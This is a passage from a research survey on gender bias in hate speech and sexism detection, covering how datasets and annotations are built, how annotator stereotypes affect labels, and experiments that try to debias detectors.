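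Wang and Song conclude that models follow a definition's omissions but resist what it includes. They base this on one omission and one inclusion in a single definition, which is little evidence for a general rule. A prompt explaining that "women like you" can express hatred of women as a group might work better. The result still gives platforms a reason to check a new policy text on every group, since a list that leaves a group out can reduce that group's protection.

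### Where the false alarms came from

Raw false-positive rates also seemed to differ between groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Many of the errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, including 8 of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people.

Most of the differences disappeared on the 96 harmless templates that exist for every group. GLM's excess of false alarms for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. No model had a clear excess for women, and GLM flagged slightly fewer harmless sentences about them than about other groups.

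This is compatible with the heavy over-flagging of gendered posts in ALTO. HateCheck's harmless templates include sentences as simple as "I love [GROUP]", whereas many of ALTO's harmless posts discuss or quote abuse. In HateCheck, MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, at similar rates for every group. Women who report abuse could still have more posts wrongly flagged in this way if they have more abuse to quote.

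### What could cause the gap

The swap shows that the word for the group changed the models' answers, but not where the models learned to treat it differently. One possible source is pretraining, which could teach a model to rate hostility towards women as less serious. A simpler possibility is that "women" appears in every kind of ordinary text, while "Muslims" and "immigrants" appear more often in discussions of prejudice, so those words alone make a sentence look more like hate speech. That would also come from pretraining, but it wouldn't require any stereotype about women.

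The gap could equally come from later training, if developers gave models more examples of abuse based on race or religion to refuse or flag. The prompt could also contribute, although adding a definition didn't remove the gap. Wang and Song tested only finished models, so they can't separate these explanations.

All four models come from Chinese companies and are cheaper than those companies' strongest systems. Every test sentence was in English. Multilingual HateCheck contains matched sentences about women in ten languages, so other researchers could calculate the same excess error for each language. To find the training stage at which the gap appears, they could run the 421 English templates on a model whose developers publish intermediate versions, such as OLMo 3, after pretraining and after each later stage.

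## Studies of labelled data and annotators

A detector could also fail women because of the labelled posts developers use to fine-tune it. Those posts might be an unrepresentative sample of abuse, or the annotators might have overlooked some of it. The detector could then miss hate speech against women even if the pretrained model had no gender bias.

### How researchers find the posts

Because hateful posts are rare, most dataset builders search where they expect abuse. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2018), in *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*, describe how they did this for AMI, a competition on detecting misogyny in Italian and English tweets. They searched Twitter for slurs such as "bitch" and "whore", monitored the accounts of likely victims, including well-known feminists, and downloaded the past tweets of users who declared a hatred of women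 in their profiles. They then used combinations of keywords to select 10,000 tweets per language, so keywords also influenced which tweets were chosen from these accounts. Six experts labelled the data. The team released 5,000 tweets per language, a little under half of them misogynous.

HatEval, a 2019 competition in English and Spanish, covered hate speech against women and immigrants. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019) collected tweets in the same three ways and took most of their training tweets about women from earlier misogyny competitions, so results on AMI and HatEval aren't fully independent. Their most frequent English keywords for women were "bitch", "hoe" and "women". About 10% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, but they raised the share to about 42% in the released data.

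EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism that began in 2021, tries harder to avoid depending on a few words. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of EXIST 2025* that the current tweet collection started from more than 400 English and Spanish expressions, including some that are less common in sexist posts. The team downloaded over 8 million tweets, dropped the rarest expressions, and chose about 20 training tweets for each of the remaining 346, with no more than one tweet per author. This prevents any single slur or abusive user from dominating the collection, but still excludes sexist tweets that contain none of the expressions.

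The choice of website also limits the data. Sheppard and Richter (2024) point out that work on sexism and misogyny has relied mainly on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a platform popular with the far right.

### How a keyword becomes evidence of hate

Imagine a very simple detector whose only clue is whether a post contains the word "women". Training gives that clue a weight:

w = log(odds of hate with the word / odds of hate without it)

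Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training posts contain "women" and 210 of those are hateful, while 210 of the other 700 are hateful. The odds that a post is hateful are 210/90, or 2.33, with the word and 210/490, or 0.43, without it. The word's weight, w, is the log of the ratio of these odds, log 5.4, or about 1.7. A detector that uses only this word gives every post containing it a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, including a report on a women's football match, although perhaps only one in a hundred posts with the word on the platform is hateful. A real detector also uses many other features of a post, so the effect of one word is usually smaller.

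Keyword searches can also cause a detector to miss misogynous posts. If nearly every misogynous training post contains a slur, the detector has few examples of condescension without slurs to learn from. Test posts usually come from the same searches, so a good test score won't reveal the problem.

On AMI's Italian test tweets, a classifier that only counted words, with no pretraining, was nearly as accurate as the best system (83.0% compared with 84.4%). The gap was wider in English (60.5% compared with 70.4%).

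The English scores were probably lower partly because the test tweets contained a different mix of misogyny. Tweets that insulted women with no larger intention made up 57% of the misogynous training tweets but 31% of the misogynous test tweets. Stereotypes, objectification and claims of male superiority rose from 18% to 57%. In Italian, their share changed much less, from 40% to 46%. This shift alone would lower the English score of a detector that had mostly learned slurs. The experts also agreed less about which English tweets were misogynous (0.81, against 0.96 in Italian), so inconsistent labels may have contributed.

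HatEval's errors fit the same explanation. The three best English systems all misclassified the same 569 test tweets. Of these, 507 were false alarms, about 29% of the harmless tweets, and the other 62 were missed hateful tweets, about 5% of the hateful ones. One false alarm was an affectionate tweet about a mother who had shown off her new shoes and jokingly called herself a "Bitch". However, these counts combine tweets about women and immigrants, and at least two of the three systems used pretrained representations of text, so pretraining could have contributed to the errors.

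In HatEval's English training data, 65% of the hateful tweets about women were labelled as attacks on an individual, compared with 6% of those about immigrants. In Spanish, the figures were 88% and 14%. The examples used to fine-tune a detector on this data are therefore mostly statements about a group when the hate is against immigrants, and mostly insults to one person when it is against women. Such insults are harder to tell apart from ordinary rudeness.

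### Bias among words for women

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, tested whether a detector's errors depend on which word a sentence uses for a woman. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained model from Google, to turn AMI's English tweets into vectors, and trained a small neural network to classify them. The network labelled 72% of the test tweets correctly, two percentage points more than the competition's winner.

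They then took 12 words for women that appeared in the training tweets, including "women" itself, and put each into the same templates. For example, "[WORD] should be protected" counts as harmless and "[WORD] should be killed" as misogynous. This produced 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous. The detector's AUC was 0.717 on the real tweets and 0.634 on the templates. Template sentences are so artificial that this drop isn't clear evidence of bias, and differences between the results for different words are better evidence.

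To find out whether the labelled data caused those differences, the team changed the data and kept the encoder fixed. They added harmless tweets from another dataset, chosen so that each word's share of misogynous tweets matched the share in the whole training set. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen tweets. The first two columns of figures below measure how much the error rates vary between words, so lower is better:

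| Training data | Variation in false positives | Variation in false negatives | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.49 | 20.64 | 0.717 | 0.634 |
| With random tweets | 12.18 | 26.90 | 0.714 | 0.638 |
| With balancing tweets | 8.80 | 12.42 | 0.700 | 0.644 |

Adding random tweets produced about 60% of the reduction in false-positive variation, so much of that reduction came from having more data. Only the balancing tweets made the false-negative rates more alike. They also made the detector miss more misogynous sentences, probably because all the added tweets were harmless.

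Since the encoder stayed the same, the labelled data must have caused at least some of the original variation. The rest could come from the encoder, a possibility Nozza and colleagues left for later work. They also compared words for women only with one another, so their results can't show whether the detector treated women worse than men.

The competition's organisers later adopted the method. The Italian test for AMI Evalita 2020 includes pairs such as the harmless "apprezziamo donne" (we appreciate women) and the misogynous "picchiamo donne" (we hit women).

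### When a report of sexism counts as sexist

Instructions to annotators can cause errors in the labels even when the annotators agree. EXIST's first task counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One of the organisers' examples comes from a woman who dozed off on the subway and woke to find a man's hand on her leg. A second task separates direct sexism from reports and criticism, but a developer who trained a moderation tool on the first label alone would teach it to flag women who describe harassment. This would happen even if the pretrained model and the annotators had no bias.

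Annotators may also lack local knowledge. Basile and colleagues combined the majority view of crowd workers with the judgements of two experts. The experts for Spanish were native or near-native speakers of the Castilian variety, but some of the tweets are in Argentine slang.

### Annotators' stereotypes

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) traced stereotypes from individual annotators to a finished dataset and the classifiers trained on it. They worked only in English. They measured stereotypes by how warm and how competent people consider a group, as psychologists often do.

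In the first study, 857 American adults rated typical members of eight groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims, on an eight-point scale for warmth (traits such as friendliness) and competence (traits such as intelligence). They then labelled 56 posts from Gab, seven about each group, that earlier annotators had found hard to agree on. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about 25%. Warmth ratings had no significant effect on either.

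The effect on labels is small. A participant who gave a group the highest competence rating would label only about 23% more posts as hateful than one who gave it the lowest. The results pool all eight groups, so they don't show how stereotypes about women affect labels. Participants may have hidden their prejudices, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. Nobody had asked those annotators about their stereotypes, so the team estimated society's stereotypes by measuring how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. As in the first study, the annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with high scores. But they labelled fewer posts about "competent" groups as hateful, the reverse of the first result. Mostafazadeh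 Davani and colleagues suggest that training made these annotators more alert to hate against marginalised groups, or that Gab users attack those groups more often.

For the third study, the team trained three classifiers on the same corpus, repeating the process 100 times with different random splits. These are the changes in errors for each extra point on their embedding-based competence score:

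| Classifier | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −20% | −10% |
| RoBERTa | −14% | +5% |
| Word counts, no pretraining | −9% | −9% |

All three classifiers produced more false positives for groups that the embeddings associated with incompetence. The result for false negatives depended on the classifier. An earlier version of the work, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), reported results only for BERT and concluded that both errors were more common for such groups, which the RoBERTa result contradicts.

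The misses are also harder to interpret because the team divided each kind of error by all the posts that mention a group, instead of dividing misses by hateful posts and false alarms by harmless ones. A group that attracts more hate can then have a higher miss rate even if the detector treats every group equally. It would also tend to have a lower false-alarm rate, so the false-alarm finding is more convincing.

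The classifier based on word counts had no pretraining, yet its false alarms followed the same pattern, so labelled posts alone can produce it. Annotators' stereotypes may not be the cause. If Gab users often attack a group, the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate speech, even when every label is correct. The pattern was stronger in BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because pretraining added to it, but those models differ from the word-count classifier in many other ways.

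### Women's and men's labels

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators' sensitivity to toxic language varied with gender, race and political views. Some dataset builders therefore control who does the labelling. The ALTO team recruited women from the regions concerned, and EXIST balances women and men among its annotators.

Six people labelled each tweet in EXIST's current collection, a woman and a man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over). For the TikTok videos that EXIST added in 2025, Plaza and colleagues used pairs of trained students, one woman and one man. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (Magnossão de Paula, Rizzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the tweet data list each annotator's gender, age group and answer, so researchers can check how often women and men disagree.

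A majority vote can hide such disagreement. EXIST's conventional evaluation counts a tweet as sexist if more than three of the six annotators say so, and it leaves out ties. If all three women consider a tweet sexist and all three men disagree, the tweet is therefore excluded, although it is the kind of tweet that would reveal a gender difference.

Since 2023, EXIST has also run a "soft" evaluation that keeps the split. If four of six annotators consider a tweet sexist, the correct answer is 0.67. One of the reported measures is cross-entropy:

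H = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of annotators who labelled the tweet "sexist" and p is the probability the model assigns to that label. When q is 0.67, the model scores 0.64 (using natural logarithms) if p is 0.67 and 1.54 if p is 0.99. Lower scores are better, so the measure penalises near-certain predictions on tweets that annotators disagree about.

A soft label records the share of annotators who called a post sexist, but not which annotators did. If three women call a post sexist and three men don't, the label is 0.5, as it is for any other even split. A detector trained on these labels can learn that a post is disputed but not that women in particular find it sexist.

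Magnossão de Paula and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R directly on the soft labels and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions reached an F1 of 0.76 for sexist tweets across English and Spanish. They compared this result with the individual models and simple baselines, but not with the same models trained on majority votes, so it doesn't show whether keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels helped.

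The 2026 edition dropped tweets and used 8,294 memes and videos. According to the EXIST website, the organisers also recorded viewers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity, to capture reactions that viewers might not report. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) describes recordings from 16 people who viewed 3,984 memes and finds that they responded differently to sexist memes than to other memes. Sixteen people are too few to establish how women's and men's reactions differ in general.

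### Whose judgements language models match

Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy used EXIST's annotator records to study prompted models in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (2025). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two small models from 2024, whether each of 7,958 English and Spanish tweets was sexist. They repeated the question six times per tweet and correlated the share of "yes" answers with the share of annotators who said yes. In some runs they told the model to answer as a woman three times and as a man three times:

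| Model and prompt | All annotators | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no persona | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.520 |
| Llama, female or male persona | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.381 |
| Gemini, no persona | 0.610 | 0.563 | 0.543 |
| Gemini, female or male persona | 0.623 | 0.562 | 0.542 |

When given no persona, both models matched women's labels slightly better than men's. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that women's viewpoints have more influence on how the models judge sexism. That would count against the idea that such models simply reproduce a male view of sexism. But the difference could also arise if the men labelled less consistently, because any model would then correlate less well with their labels, whichever group's view it reflected. Random variation between annotators already helps to explain why both models matched the labels of all six annotators together better than those of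 the three women or the three men.

Even with a high correlation, a model could label far fewer tweets as sexist than women do, and a detector that did this would miss more sexist tweets. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models miss sexism that women recognise.

Persona prompts were no substitute for women's judgements. Telling Llama to answer as a woman reduced its correlation with women's labels from 0.546 to 0.345, and the same instruction made almost no difference to Gemini. These figures might change with different methods, since the study used English prompts even for Spanish tweets and counted refusals to answer as "sexist".

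### Separating labels from pretraining

The labelled-data explanation fits fine-tuned detectors best. Nozza and colleagues altered how much errors varied between words without changing the encoder, and a word-count classifier with no pretraining showed the same link between stereotypes and false positives. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis likewise found that changing the labelled comments reduced the gender gap more reliably than debiasing the model before fine-tuning.

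A prompted model has no labelled training set for the task, so poor sampling of labelled data can't directly explain why Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about women than about other groups. Human judgements can still affect the model through later training, for example if the people who rate its answers take threats against women less seriously. The training text could also include public hate speech datasets with their labels. For prompted models, the possible sources of bias to compare are therefore pretraining and later training, and outsiders rarely have access to the data for either.

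To measure both influences in a fine-tuned detector, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the labelled data in one experiment. They could pretrain two copies of a model, fine-tune each on two labelled sets, and test all four detectors on the same posts. Here are invented false-negative gaps between women and another group, in percentage points:

| | Keyword-sampled labels | Balanced labels |
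|---|---|---|
| Sexist pretraining text | 12 | 6 |
| Neutral pretraining text | 10 | 4 |

In this example, changing the labelled data shifts the gap by 6 points, and changing the pretraining text shifts it by 2. If the sexist text made a difference only with the keyword-sampled labels, the two causes would be reinforcing each other, and an experiment that varied only one of them might not reveal the interaction.

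Existing experiments usually vary either the pretraining or the labels, but not both. *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* kept the labels for an English sexism task fixed and pretrained RoBERTa further on 2 million Reddit and Gab texts. Macro-F1 on the test set rose only from 0.851 to 0.853. Feng and colleagues also kept the labels fixed, although they, unlike LCT-1, compared groups.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of which posts are chosen from the effect of who labels them. They could do this with EXIST's tweets by training one copy of a pretrained model on the women's labels and another on the men's, with the same tweets and settings. They would have to test both copies on sentences that women and men label the same way, since a test labelled only by women would favour the first copy. Any consistent difference between the copies across repeated training runs would then come from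 the annotators.

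## Experiments that try to reduce the bias

Developers can try to reduce a detector's gender bias by changing the pretrained model, the labelled posts or the fine-tuning procedure. A remedy works if the detector then misses less abuse of women or flags less harmless text about them, without losing much accuracy. Few experiments measure all of these outcomes, and several report only the pretrained model's bias score.

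### Removing gender from word embeddings

Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats gender as a direction in the space of word embeddings. It has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which pairs such as "he" and "she" most consistently differ.
2. Neutralise the words that should have no gender, such as "nurse", by subtracting the part of each embedding that lies along this direction, as SentDebias does for sentences.
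3. Equalise "he" and "she" by making them mirror images, equally close to every neutral word.

In this invented example, each word has only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| he | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) |

Before debiasing, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.80 with "she" and 0.60 with "he". Afterwards both are 0.70.

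Soft debiasing shrinks the gender component of neutral words instead of deleting it. It applies one transformation to the whole embedding space, chosen to change the similarities between words as little as possible while leaving little gender in the neutral words. Raising the setting λ, which controls this balance, removes more gender but distorts more of the other relationships between words.

Even hard debiasing leaves some gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg found that words with the same stereotype still cluster together afterwards. For example, "nurse" remains close to "receptionist" even when neither is closer to "she" than to "he".

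### Better bias scores and more missed hate

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested both methods on English posts. They took three sets of ready-made embeddings (Skipgrams, FastText and GloVe), made a hard-debiased and a soft-debiased version of each, and trained a small neural network on every version. They froze the embeddings so that this training couldn't restore the gender associations.

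The experiments used two datasets to measure two kinds of harm. The first has about 45,000 posts, labelled as offensive or not and by whom they target, so it can show whether a detector misses more abuse of women than of men. The second has about 83,000 tweets with the author's gender, so it can show whether a detector wrongly flags more posts by women than by men.

Debiasing improved many of the bias scores but not all. Soft debiasing of Skipgrams, for example, weakened the link between gendered words and supposedly neutral ones (the score rose from 0.813 to 0.896, where 1 means no link). But it strengthened stereotyped analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" (the score rose from 0.147 to 0.212, where 0 is best).

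The effect on missed abuse was inconsistent too. The figures below are log odds. A positive number in the first column means that the detector was more likely to miss abuse of women than of men:

| Embeddings | Original | Change with hard debiasing | Change with soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipgrams | −0.42 | +0.68 | +0.70 |
| FastText | +0.26 | +0.42 | −0.10 |
| GloVe | +0.54 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

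The paper's caption describes every figure as a comparison with men, but the paper's significance tests fit better if the debiased figures are changes from the original, so this report presents them that way. On that reading, the original Skipgrams had about 34% lower odds of missing abuse of women than abuse of men. After either kind of debiasing, the odds of missing abuse of women were about 30% higher than with the original.

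The two Skipgram changes were the only statistically significant changes in missed hate, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.042. They are fairly weak evidence of harm, because the team ran 18 such tests across gender and race, of which about one would fall below 0.05 by chance, and the two Skipgram tests share the same original model. There is even less evidence of a benefit, since none of the reductions for women was significant. Debiasing also lowered the Skipgram detector's F1 on offensive posts from 0.880 to 0.864.

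False alarms on women's own posts didn't clearly decrease either. The largest change was an increase with soft-debiased FastText, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Sun and colleagues did find one bias score that seemed useful. It measures how close gendered words are to positive and negative words, and detectors whose embeddings scored better on it missed relatively less abuse of women. In one example of how this might work, soft debiasing of Skipgrams raised the detector's score for "Well that's ok-you're a girl" from 0.16 to 0.69, so the detector caught a put-down it had previously missed. Yet the same embeddings, which improved most on the bias score, also had one of the two significant increases in missed abuse of women. The overall relationship may therefore be due more to differences between the three sets of embeddings than to debiasing.

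### English and Turkish tweets

Şahinuç, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of gender bias on hate speech detection*, tested hard debiasing in English and Turkish. They used 20,000 tweets about gender in each language, labelled hateful, offensive or normal. In English, they used the difference between "she" and "he" as the gender direction. Turkish pronouns have no gender, so they used "kadın" (woman) and "adam" (man) instead.

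They also debiased English BERT by swapping the male and female pronouns in a collection of sentences and training the model further to predict hidden words in them. They gave the comparison model the same extra training on the unswapped sentences, so the extra text alone can't explain any gain. They couldn't repeat this in Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns.

| Detector | F1, original | F1, debiased |
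|---|---|---|
| English fastText | 0.712 | 0.709 |
| Turkish fastText | 0.655 | 0.663 |
| English BERT | 0.797 | 0.807 |

All three changes are small. F1 here is an average over the three labels, so it doesn't distinguish missed hate from false alarms, or hate against women from hate against other targets. One example suggests how debiasing could help. The original Turkish detector labelled a sentence about preparations for a feminist women's strike as hate speech, and the debiased one labelled it normal. Şahinuç and colleagues suggest that debiasing may have moved words such as "feminist" away from hateful ones.

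### Debiasing a multilingual model

Training a multilingual model on both the original text and a gender-swapped copy can also reduce its stereotypes. For example, researchers pair "The doctor went to his home" with "The doctor went to her home". Such pairs are difficult to produce in dozens of languages.

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, solved this by translation. They chose 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences connected with India, swapped the gendered words and personal names, and then had a machine translate the result into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. To measure bias, they gave models sentences such as "[NAME] likes to ____" with male and female names and compared the completions. A score of 1 means complete bias and 0 means none. These are the averages for the six Indian languages:

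| Swapped text used for extra training | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The tested language only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Text in several related languages worked best. English text alone lowered XLM-R's bias in English from 0.78 to 0.61 but barely reduced it in the other languages. A developer who debiases a multilingual model in English and checks it only in English could therefore overestimate the effect in other languages. The effect there could even be harmful. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning mBERT on English data increased bias in French and German.

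Vashishtha and colleagues also tried self-debiasing, which doesn't change the model. The tester adds a sentence stating that the following text discriminates by gender, notes which words become more likely, and suppresses those words in the real answer. This raised XLM-R's score slightly and IndicBERT's from 0.83 to about 0.90. It had reduced bias in most of the single-language models they tested with a different measure.

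Later projects extend word swapping to more languages. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) applies it to Maltese models, where it changed 17.4% of the sentences. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) translates lists of gender, race and religion terms from English into four other languages and swaps the terms throughout a multilingual text collection. The experiment on Indian languages didn't test hate speech detection, so it can't show whether its debiased models miss less abuse of women.

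### Debiasing once and reusing the model

If debiasing survived fine-tuning, one team could debias a model and everyone else could build on it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using English RoBERTa, in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Sivakumar and colleagues cite this paper as support for bias transfer.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset with an extra penalty for relying on group names:

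loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when someone deletes the group name w from post x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "I am a woman" scores 0.8 and the sentence without "woman" scores 0.3, φ is 0.5. Training pushes that difference towards zero. The team then replaced the final classification layer with a new one and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without a penalty.

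The two datasets came from Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To count false alarms, the team used 25,000 harmless New York Times sentences that each contain a group name:

| Method | F1, Gab | False alarms, Gab | F1, Stormfront | False alarms, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.6 | 27.9% | 53.7 | 26.9% |
| Starting from the other dataset, no penalty | 47.8 | 33.3% | 55.8 | 23.0% |
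| Starting from the other dataset, with penalty | 49.9 | 24.7% | 56.4 | 18.8% |
| Penalty during the final fine-tuning | 43.4 | 18.8% | 51.5 | 16.3% |

Some of the benefit carried over without reducing accuracy. Applying the penalty directly in the final fine-tuning removed more false alarms but lowered F1, by six points on Gab. False-alarm rates varied between training runs, by 5 to 10 points in several cases, so the three-point improvement on Gab could be chance. The team reports neither a separate result for women nor the share of hateful posts missed for each group.

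In a separate test of gender stereotypes, Jin and colleagues debiased a model for classifying occupations and then fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns. The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, smaller than the 10.5 points after starting from the occupation model without debiasing, but larger than the 8.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

A newer method tries to balance stereotypes directly. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) gave three language models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Their training lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other one, and adds a penalty of (p_stereotypical − p_other)² to keep the two probabilities close. A fourth term limits how much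 the model's behaviour changes overall.

The penalty matters because unlearning can overcorrect. Gemma originally gave the stereotypical answer a probability of 81%. Ordinary unlearning lowered it to 0%, which reversed the bias, while the balanced version lowered it to 45%.

The team then used the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from tables of personal data. When the models made these predictions themselves, 23 of 27 measures of gender fairness improved, with no significant loss of accuracy. Among the exceptions, Llama's score for unequal error rates on the credit data nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.240.

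This is some of the best evidence that changing a pretrained model's stereotypes can make its later decisions fairer, but it doesn't transfer easily to hate speech detection. A model that predicts whether someone can repay a loan can ignore gender without losing much, because the answer should not depend on gender. But to detect attacks on women, a model has to consider whom a post is about.

### Changing the labelled posts

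*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) began with a detector that labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. It was trained on 18,000 English tweets, a third of them sexist, which the dataset's makers had found by searching for terms such as "feminazi". Words referring to women were therefore common in sexist tweets and rare in harmless ones.

They tried three remedies, alone and together. They replaced the word embeddings with a debiased version, added copies of the training tweets with the genders swapped, and trained the detector on a larger and more balanced collection of abusive tweets before fine-tuning it on the sexist ones. They measured the gaps on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. These are the results for one of their three neural networks, with the gaps in percentage points:

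| Remedy | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates | False-negative gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 30.1 | 25.4 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Debiased embeddings and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Larger collection first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

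Debiased embeddings alone barely reduced the gaps. Most of the reduction came from gender swapping, which also narrowed the gap in Elsafoury and Katsigiannis's experiments. Together the two remedies cut the gaps by 98% and 89%. The headline claim that they reduce gender bias by 90–98% comes from these figures.

A detector can have equal error rates for women and men and still perform poorly. The detector with the smallest gaps between those rates had an AUC of only 0.667 on the templates, not far above guessing. The detector with all three remedies had larger gaps but was much better at telling abusive sentences from harmless ones.

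The gaps also don't show which group gained. Park and colleagues write that the bias was always towards female words, which presumably means the original detector flagged sentences about women more readily. If so, it raised more false alarms about women but missed less abuse of them. Closing the false-negative gap could therefore mean catching more abuse of men, missing more abuse of women, or both.

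The choice of dataset mattered more than any remedy. The same network, trained only on the larger dataset with ordinary embeddings, had gaps of 1.7 and 3.7 points and an AUC of 0.997 on the templates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the larger dataset covers abuse in general, as the templates do, while the smaller one covers sexism.

### Why swapping is harder in other languages

In Spanish, as in the French version of HateCheck, replacing a noun with one of the other gender requires changing other words too. A program that replaces only the noun in "Esa mujer es una mentirosa" (that woman is a liar) produces "Esa hombre es una mentirosa" instead of "Ese hombre es un mentiroso". A detector trained on such sentences may learn to recognise bad grammar.

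Hindi verbs also change with gender, so Vashishtha and colleagues had to write separate male and female versions of "likes to" before they could test for bias. Translating a sentence pair into a language without gendered pronouns can remove the contrast that made the pair useful. In Turkish, for example, "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are the same sentence.

Translating the gender-swapped sentences avoids most grammatical errors but introduces translation errors, especially in languages with little training text. Slang, which is common in abuse, would be mistranslated most often.

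### Correcting the labels

Balancing the data doesn't correct the labels if annotators wrongly marked harmless posts as abusive. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared automatic debiasing with changing the labels. They focused on African American English, which toxicity detectors flag too often, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 English tweets.

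The researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite each tweet in that dialect as white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled the original toxic but a detector classified the rewritten version as harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

Without any remedy, the detector wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in the dialect. The best automatic method, which trains only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify, lowered this to 13.7%. Relabelling lowered it to 12.7%, and F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6. That F1 may understate the new detector's quality, because the test tweets contain the same kind of labelling mistakes.

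The hardest-third method also reduced false alarms from 10.2% to 6.3% on tweets that contain words such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim", without lowering overall F1. There is no separate figure for women.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic relabelling in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. Their method also can't simply be repeated for gender, because changing the group a tweet is about may change its correct label, while rewriting it in another dialect should not. For hate speech against women, people would have to review the labels. EXIST's separate labels for reports and criticism of sexism are an easy place to start.

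### Making the detector read the whole sentence

Most of these remedies need a list of group names. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) removed that need by changing the fine-tuning of BERT so that no single word could dominate.

BERT builds its representation of each word by distributing attention over all the words in the sentence. If a_ij is the share that word i gives to word j, the entropy of that distribution is:

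H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

In a four-word sentence, a word that gives 85% of its attention to itself and 5% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.59. If it spreads its attention evenly, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. The method averages the entropy over the words in each layer and subtracts it from the loss:

loss = classification loss − α Σ_layers H

Training therefore rewards the model for using more of the sentence.

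The team tested this on the English and Italian AMI tweets and on template sentences with different words for women. As a comparison, they used a method that penalises reliance on a fixed list of group names. AUC and F1 are out of 100:

| Detector | AUC, English templates | F1, English tweets | AUC, Italian templates | F1, Italian tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 | 47.3 | 83.6 |
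| BERT with a list of group names | 78.1 | 60.5 | 45.5 | 81.7 |
| BERT with attention regularisation | 80.1 | 70.8 | 48.6 | 84.7 |

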